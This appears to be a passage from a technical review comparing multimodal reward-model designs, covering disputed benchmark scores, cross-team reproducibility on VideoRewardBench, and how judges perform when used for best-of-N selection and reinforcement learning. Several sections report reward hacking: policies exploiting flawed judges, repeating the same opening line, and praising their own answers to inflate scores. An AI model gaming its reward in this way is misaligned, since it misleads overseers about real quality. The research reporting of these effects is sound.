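Position preference alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If every reply was readable and the published 71.9% is the accuracy with the chosen answer first, accuracy with the chosen answer second would have to be 29.7% for the average over both orders to be 50.8%. R1-Reward would then pick the first answer 72% of the time when it was better and 70% of the time when it was worse, so it would have almost no ability to judge.

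Failed extraction probably accounts for much of the rest. In the re-test, R1-Reward gets 27.5% of the coding pairs right. If its readable verdicts were right half the time and unreadable replies counted as errors, 45% of the replies would have been unreadable. Replies that loop endlessly are still failures for a developer who needs a verdict every time, but the re-test may understate how well R1-Reward judges when it finishes. The published scores probably overstate it.

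The DT2IT-MRM team competes with R1-Reward on these benchmarks, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Nobody appears to have published one on the three disputed benchmarks, and the R1-Reward team doesn't appear to have replied. Other 2026 papers still use the published scores, including *MSRL* by Wang and colleagues and *Rationale Matters*. The earlier *BaseReward*, which has the same first author as *R1-Reward*, also used them.

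Yang and colleagues also copied the three disputed scores, which gives R1-Reward an average of 66.5% over their six benchmarks. With the re-test scores, the average would be 52.0%. But they ran R1-Reward themselves on the other three benchmarks, where it did somewhat better than its untrained base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When picking the best of four answers about images, for example, it was right 58.8% of the time and the base model 52.5%. This suggests that R1-Reward works as a judge, though it doesn't confirm the published scores.

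### Why BaseReward's scores don't add up

The *DT2IT-MRM* paper also objects that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent with its overall score. Zhang and colleagues report 68.55% on general requests, 92.19% on hallucination and 81.82% on reasoning. The released benchmark has 181, 749 and 317 pairs in these categories, so the overall score should be:

```
(181 × 68.55 + 749 × 92.19 + 317 × 81.82) / 1,247 = 86.1
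```

BaseReward's published overall score is 82.16%, but calculating it from the category scores gives 86.1%. Using the slightly larger categories in the paper by Li and colleagues that introduced the benchmark also gives 86.1%. The same calculation for DT2IT-MRM matches its published score of 83.5%. The mismatch affects which model ranks first, because BaseReward would be ahead of DT2IT-MRM if its category scores were right for the standard categories.

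The decimals suggest a harmless explanation. No whole number of correct answers out of 749 gives 92.19%, but 413 out of 448 does. The other scores fit categories of 484 and 318 pairs:

```
labelled hallucination:    413 / 448   = 92.19%
labelled reasoning:        396 / 484   = 81.82%
labelled general:          218 / 318   = 68.55%
all pairs:               1,027 / 1,250 = 82.16%
```

These sizes add up to the 1,250 pairs of the original benchmark, and the total matches the published score exactly. The original benchmark has 318 reasoning pairs, so the labels "reasoning" and "general" are probably swapped. The other 932 pairs seem to be split between general requests and hallucination differently than in the original benchmark.

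R1-Reward's published scores have the same problem. With the standard sizes, its category scores would give an overall score of 77.2%, but the published figure is 71.92%. The unusual sizes fit again, this time without a swap. With 309 of 484 general pairs, 384 of 448 hallucination pairs and 206 of 318 reasoning pairs correct, the total is 899 of 1,250, or 71.92%. The same sizes also reproduce five of the seven overall scores in BaseReward's reward-head experiment, including the linear head's 71.2%, which the standard sizes can't reproduce.

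If this reconstruction is right, BaseReward's overall score of 82.2% is unaffected, but its category scores and macro accuracy aren't comparable with those of models tested on the standard categories. Its reasoning score would drop from 81.8% to 68.6%, eight points below DT2IT-MRM's. That fits the reward-head experiment, where every version scored between 64% and 68% on reasoning and between 76% and 80% on general requests. The matched comparison of designs in *BaseReward* would still be fair if every design used the same categories, but its "hallucination" and "general" scores may cover unusual mixtures of pairs.

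The unusual division may be widespread. UnifiedReward's published scores are 76.5% on general requests, 58.1% on hallucination and 65.1% on reasoning, while DT2IT-MRM measured 45.9%, 66.6% and 64.0%. Only the reasoning scores are close, and that category is the same in both divisions. Proxy-GRM's hallucination score of 93.08% is also impossible with 749 pairs but equals 417 out of 448. The developers may have reused R1-Reward's evaluation code. If so, and if that code kept the chosen answer first, Proxy-GRM's scores could be too high as well. This is conjecture, but a test with the answers in random order would settle it.

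None of this replaces a re-test of BaseReward. The DT2IT-MRM team says nobody outside the BaseReward team can run one, because the model isn't public and parts of its training data are unavailable. The 1.3-point gap between the two models on VL-RewardBench is also smaller than the sampling error of either score, which is about two points.

### The same experiment with opposite results

A comparison in *R1-Reward* raises a more serious problem for the ranking of designs. Before *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues had already trained discriminative, semi-scalar and generative models on the same 200,000 pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model. Macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench, calculated from the category scores in each paper, was:

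| Design | *R1-Reward*, % | *BaseReward*, % |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 53.8 | 75.6 |
| Semi-scalar, critiques by GPT-4o | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Generative, long reasoning, imitation only | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Generative, long reasoning, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The generative scores are identical because the later paper reuses them, and the semi-scalar score barely changes. But the discriminative model gains 22 points and moves from last place to first. In *R1-Reward*, it does poorly in all three categories, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the semi-scalar model's critiques help it detect hallucinations.

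Both discriminative models have a two-layer reward head. The activation function can't account for the difference, since a two-layer head without one still reached 71.0% in *BaseReward*. Other training settings, such as the learning rate, may explain it. The discriminative model was a baseline in the first paper and the main subject of the second, so it probably received more tuning the second time. The semi-scalar design has never been the focus of such tuning on this base model, and its 62.8% may improve similarly with more tuning.

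### VideoRewardBench

Video is a harder test for models trained mostly on images. In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models of all three designs on 1,563 preference pairs covering long descriptions, short factual answers, specialist knowledge, reasoning and safety. The team screened most of the factual questions, removing any that a strong model could answer without the video or that the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. Chosen and rejected answers average 103 and 105 words, so favoring long or short answers in general should help a model little.

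The abstract names GPT-4o as the best judge, with 57.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 63.6% in the paper's own results. The next table includes the accuracy without the 351 safety pairs, calculated from the category scores:

| Judge | Design | All pairs, % | Without safety, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative, general-purpose | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative, general-purpose | 63.2 | 57.5 |
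| LLaVA-Critic-72B | generative, trained as a judge | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | generative, trained as a judge | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | discriminative | 60.5 | 54.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | discriminative | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | semi-scalar | 51.2 | 47.1 |

Skywork-VL Reward is seven points ahead of IXC-2.5-Reward on all pairs but three points behind when safety pairs are excluded. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has the same safety score of 80.1% without reward training, so the training may have contributed little to that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge in the table whose lead doesn't depend on safety.

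The semi-scalar model, MM-RLHF-Reward, comes last here, and this time its base model explains its low score less well. That base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scores 55.2% as an untrained generative judge, four points more than MM-RLHF-Reward, even though MM-RLHF-Reward's training data included video. Three generative judges built on the same base score between 54.4% and 57.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of video frames. LLaVA-Critic-72B improved from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. MM-RLHF-Reward changed least of the six models tested and declined slightly at first, so it may make little use of what happens between frames. Summing the scores from seven sampled critiques raised MM-RLHF-Reward's accuracy from 54.5% to 56.5%, but majority voting brought no gain. The separate team that built the model had found that averaging made its results worse, so the effect may depend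 on the task or on how the critiques are sampled.

By April 2026, the best scores had risen modestly. Yang and colleagues report macro accuracies of 68.2% for GPT-5, 67.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.3% for their four-billion-parameter discriminative model. When they trained the same kind of reward model from Qwen3-VL-4B, it scored 64.9%, the same as Qwen3-VL-4B used as a generative judge without that training. On video, trained discriminative models are therefore competitive for their size but don't have the clear lead they have on VL-RewardBench.

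### How well two teams' results agree

VideoRewardBench also allows a rare check on reproducibility, because two separate groups ran many of the same models on it. Zhang and colleagues share most of their members with the DT2IT-MRM team, while Yang and colleagues work at the University of Washington. Their macro accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Judge | Design | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
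|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative, general-purpose | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | generative, general-purpose | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | generative, general-purpose | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| R1-Reward | generative, trained as a judge | 38.4 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | generative, trained as a judge | 56.9 | 14.7 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | discriminative | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | discriminative | 54.4 | 57.1 |
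| MM-RLHF-Reward | semi-scalar | 51.6 | 52.2 |

The two teams' scores differ by less than three points for six of the eight judges. For the other two, both generative models trained as judges, the scores differ by 23 and 42 points, and each team reported the higher score for one of them. Guessing on pairs in random order would score about 50%, so unreadable replies are a likely cause of the scores of 38.4% and 14.7%.

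The benchmark paper contains further evidence of this for R1-Reward. Its evaluation limited replies to 2,048 tokens and always took the most probable next token, a setting in which a model that starts to repeat itself often can't stop. With random sampling and a majority vote instead, going from one reply to nine raised R1-Reward's score by 14.3 points, compared with 5.5 for its base model. A model that often fails to finish has more chances to produce a readable verdict when it makes several attempts.

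R1-Reward is within two points of Skywork-VL Reward, which has the same base model, when Yang and colleagues' result of 61.2% is used. It trails by 22 points when the other team's 38.4% is used. The apparent advantage of one design over the other on this benchmark therefore depends mostly on which team ran the generative judge.

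## Which design trains and selects better answers

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers collected in advance. In contrast, best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour answers that the reward model scores highly, so they tend to pick out ones that it scores too highly.

Suppose a reward model ranks descriptions of the kitchen table perfectly, except that it gives a very high score to any answer ending with "I have checked every object against the photograph." If 1% of answers end this way, the fault lowers accuracy on random pairs by about one percentage point. But a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one such answer, and best-of-16 would then choose it even if it wrongly mentioned a newspaper. In reinforcement learning, answers ending with the sentence would receive a high reward, and after enough training nearly every answer would probably end with it.

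Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, and that gap affects training with GRPO. A more accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse policy.

### Judges of short stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured this difference for generative judges of creative writing. Some of their judges output only "A" or "B", and others reasoned first. The experiment had three steps:

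1. A 32-billion-parameter model, the gold judge, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs.
2. The gold judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these labels. The answer-only judges imitated the verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO.
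3. Each small judge trained a language model, called the policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the result through DPO. Pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out did not count.

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, but here the policy kept writing new ones, so the judges had to compare stories increasingly unlike those they had learned from. Every ten training steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared these, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

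```
P(policy i beats policy j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(R_i - R_j) / 400))
```

When the judge and policy each had four billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, compared with 803 for the policy trained by the reasoning judge. With a 158-point gap, the gold judge would prefer the first policy's stories about 71% of the time.

The second policy's rating from the gold judge then fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the reasoning judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings are on different scales, but they moved in opposite directions, so the policy was learning to raise its rating from the training judge in ways that lowered its rating from the gold judge. The 501 is somewhat noisy, since the rating was still 577 ten steps earlier.

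The reasoning judges were nevertheless more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size when they compared human-written stories. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, the most accurate did not train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a four-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training. It was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

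One reason is that errors on different pairs have different effects. For a single pair, let Δ be how much more strongly the policy favours the better story than it did before training, measured in log-probability. If the judge gives the wrong label, the DPO gradient changes by:

```
gradient with wrong label - gradient with right label = β × gradient of Δ
```

The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. Two judges with the same number of errors can therefore train a policy differently, and the relevant pairs are those the policy generates during training, not those in the test set. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure the gradients.

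The answer-only judge led to a higher peak in seven of eight combinations of judge and policy size, all except one with the smallest policy. Averaged over all eight, the peak was 126 points higher. Policies trained by answer-only judges also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130. However, each combination had only one training run.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In a separate pool of ratings, replacing the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the five best ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1,467 to 1,630. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

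These results depend heavily on the gold judge, which is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family and so may share preferences with the answer-only judges that are unrelated to writing quality. When another, much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the peak of each run, it preferred those from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run began with the same line, which suggests that a policy can exploit the gold judge too.

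The two kinds of judge also differ in how they were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself causes the decline. It also doesn't include any model with a reward head. The closest is the answer-only judge, which writes only its verdict, but it takes both stories as input at once.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO requires a numerical score for every answer, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of converting these judgments into scores loses much of the information a generative judge can provide. They trained a discriminative and a generative model on the same preference labels. The generative model was much better at ranking pairs on two text benchmarks, but a language model trained with it was only slightly better than one trained with the discriminative model.

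In the usual conversion, the reward is the judge's probability that an answer beats a single reference answer. After written reasoning, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues count wins instead:

```
comparing all answers:    reward = 0.1 × number of other answers in the group it beats
using reference answers:  reward = 0.1 × number of reference answers it beats
```

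An invented example with four answers shows the effect on the advantages that GRPO computes:

| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage | Wins within the group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.01 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.03 | -0.99 | 1 | -0.45 |
| D | 0.02 | -1.01 | 0 | -1.34 |

With probabilities, training reinforces A and B almost equally. With win counts, it reinforces A three times as strongly as B.

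Comparing all the answers can produce circular preferences. To remove them, the method accepts the preferences with the clearest majority of votes first and drops any that contradict them. Without this step, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

The reference answers stay the same throughout training. If the policy kept generating new ones, the references would improve as the policy did, and the same answer would receive a lower and lower reward.

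When answers compete with each other, their win counts only partly preserve how much better one answer is than another, although Wang and colleagues say that win counts also preserve this information. Eight answers in a consistent order always have win counts of 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. Comparing each answer with reference answers avoids this problem, because eight equally good answers would beat about the same number of reference answers.

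The next table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before it answers, with judges of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test chat answers, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
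| Generative model, probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative model, all answers compared | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, eight reference answers | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Generative model, eight reference answers, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

With probabilities as rewards, the generative judge does better than the discriminative judge on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on the other two tests. With win counts, it leads on all three by about four to eight points, even without voting. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with three-billion-parameter judges, the order on AlpacaEval 2 was the same: 27.8% with the discriminative judge, 30.9% with probabilities and 34.5% with reference answers.

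The comparison between designs is fairly well controlled, since the judges share a base model and preference labels. But the generative judge also learned from the annotators' written reasons, which could explain part of its lead over the discriminative model. Those reasons can't explain the gain from using win counts instead of probabilities, because the generative judge was trained on them in both cases.

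Wang and colleagues also did not try ranking the discriminative model's scores and using the ranks as rewards, a useful control that would have taken almost no extra work. If that had worked equally well, the advantage would come from ranking and not from the generative design.

They also kept the checkpoint from each run that did best on a validation set, so the table would not show a late decline like the one in the story-writing experiment.

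### Multimodal training across designs

Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward, their discriminative model, by using it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all had known answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues compared four sources of reward:

- **Exact match:** 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.
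- **BaseReward:** the model's score.
- **Exact match plus BaseReward:** 1 for a match, and otherwise the sigmoid of BaseReward's score.
- **R1-Reward:** the sum of an answer's preference scores against the other seven. The judge compared every pair in both orders, which takes 56 judgments per prompt.

| Test | Before training | Exact match | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Exact match plus BaseReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
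| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench, general | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MMStar, general | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V*, visual search | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild, conversation | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
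| WildVision, conversation | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista, mathematics | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, BaseReward beats R1-Reward on seven of nine benchmarks, usually by about a point, with the largest gap on WildVision (2.6 points). R1-Reward is slightly ahead on MMBench and MathVista, although the paper says BaseReward is superior on all benchmarks. Much of the training time with R1-Reward went into waiting for its judgments.

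The experiment compares BaseReward, a discriminative model, with R1-Reward, a generative one. It is weak evidence about the designs themselves, because BaseReward learned from 2.8 million preference pairs and R1-Reward from about 200,000. R1-Reward also tended to get stuck repeating itself, which could have weakened its rewards.

The results more strongly support checking answers where possible. Exact matching improved mathematics scores, while neither reward model did. However, exact matching lowered both conversation scores, which BaseReward raised. Combining the two gave the best or joint-best score on eight of the nine tests.

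However, the combined reward gives a wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 3 a reward of 0.95, almost as much as a correct one. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the size of this problem depends on where BaseReward's scores lie. Centring the scores on zero might be worthwhile for this use.

*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest multimodal result for a generative judge. It extends DeepSeek-GRM's approach to images. The judge writes principles for comparing two answers, reasons about both and scores each. It was trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward as DeepSeek-GRM. The judge generalised better when it found its own principles than when it selected them from a reference set.

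To train a policy, the judge compares answers within a group in pairs, and each answer's reward combines the results. This is close to the all-answers version of RRC, which came out more than a year later. Across four multimodal models and seven benchmarks, the method improved performance by 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training with a discriminative model. Within a certain range, the benefit grew almost in proportion to the number of answers per prompt. That growth disappeared when Zhou and colleagues removed either the generative judge or the group comparison.

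This comparison is between designs, and it favours the generative one. But the two methods differ in both the judge and the use of group comparisons, so the gap between 18.1% and 5.3% can't be attributed to the judge alone. *You Only Judge Once* shows that a discriminative model can also compare several answers.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a real case of the fault in the kitchen table example. After too much training with an over-trained judge, policies began to praise their own answers. The judge rewarded this, and so did some benchmarks graded by a multimodal model, on which these policies scored exceptionally high. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved.

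None of these multimodal experiments includes a semi-scalar model. Outside pair ranking, the best evidence for that design is CLoud's gain of less than two points in best-of-16 selection on text.

### Selection and training with discriminative models

The downstream tests in *DT2IT-MRM* compare only discriminative models, so they can't show which design is best. They do show how well accuracy predicts usefulness when the design stays the same. Zhang and colleagues first used three reward models to select the best of four answers. In a separate experiment, they had the reward models label preference pairs and trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on them with DPO. For that model, the results were:

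| Reward model | VL-RewardBench accuracy, % | Best-of-4, LLaVA-in-the-Wild | Best-of-4, LLaVA-Wilder | After DPO, LLaVA-in-the-Wild | After DPO, LLaVA-Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 60.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 75.6 | 64.5 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 80.6 | 63.1 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 84.6 | 73.3 |

DT2IT-MRM, the most accurate of the three reward models, also selects the best answers and provides the best labels for training. Skywork-VL Reward is more accurate than IXC-2.5-Reward and selects better answers, but the model trained on its labels does worse. This is also true on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, where the trained model scores 3.04 after DPO with Skywork-VL Reward and 3.11 after DPO with IXC-2.5-Reward. The selection and DPO experiments start from different baseline scores, so their gains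 can't be compared directly.

Selection also worked for two other base models, with one exception. On MM-Vet, which tests combinations of visual skills, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.8 without a reward model. Selecting from four answers with DT2IT-MRM raised this to 58.7, but selecting with IXC-2.5-Reward lowered it to 56.8 and with Skywork-VL Reward to 54.9.

Yang and colleagues also compared two discriminative reward models, one that scored a prompt's answers together and one that scored each answer separately. They used each to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers per prompt. Joint scoring raised the win rate on WildVision from 54.6% to 60.2%, while separate scoring raised it to 55.8%. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, joint scoring improved the result from 92.4 to 97.0, and separate scoring lowered it to 91.6. The policy trained with separate scoring also got worse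 on several of 24 standard image and video tests.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to direct comparison between answers. But GRPO already measures each score against the group's average, so separate scores become relative too. A simpler explanation is that joint scoring was more accurate. With Molmo2-4B as the base model, it beat separate scoring by almost 11 points on average over the six benchmarks in their matched test. With Qwen3-VL-4B the average gap was only two points, so repeating the experiment with that model would better show whether comparing answers directly helps training.
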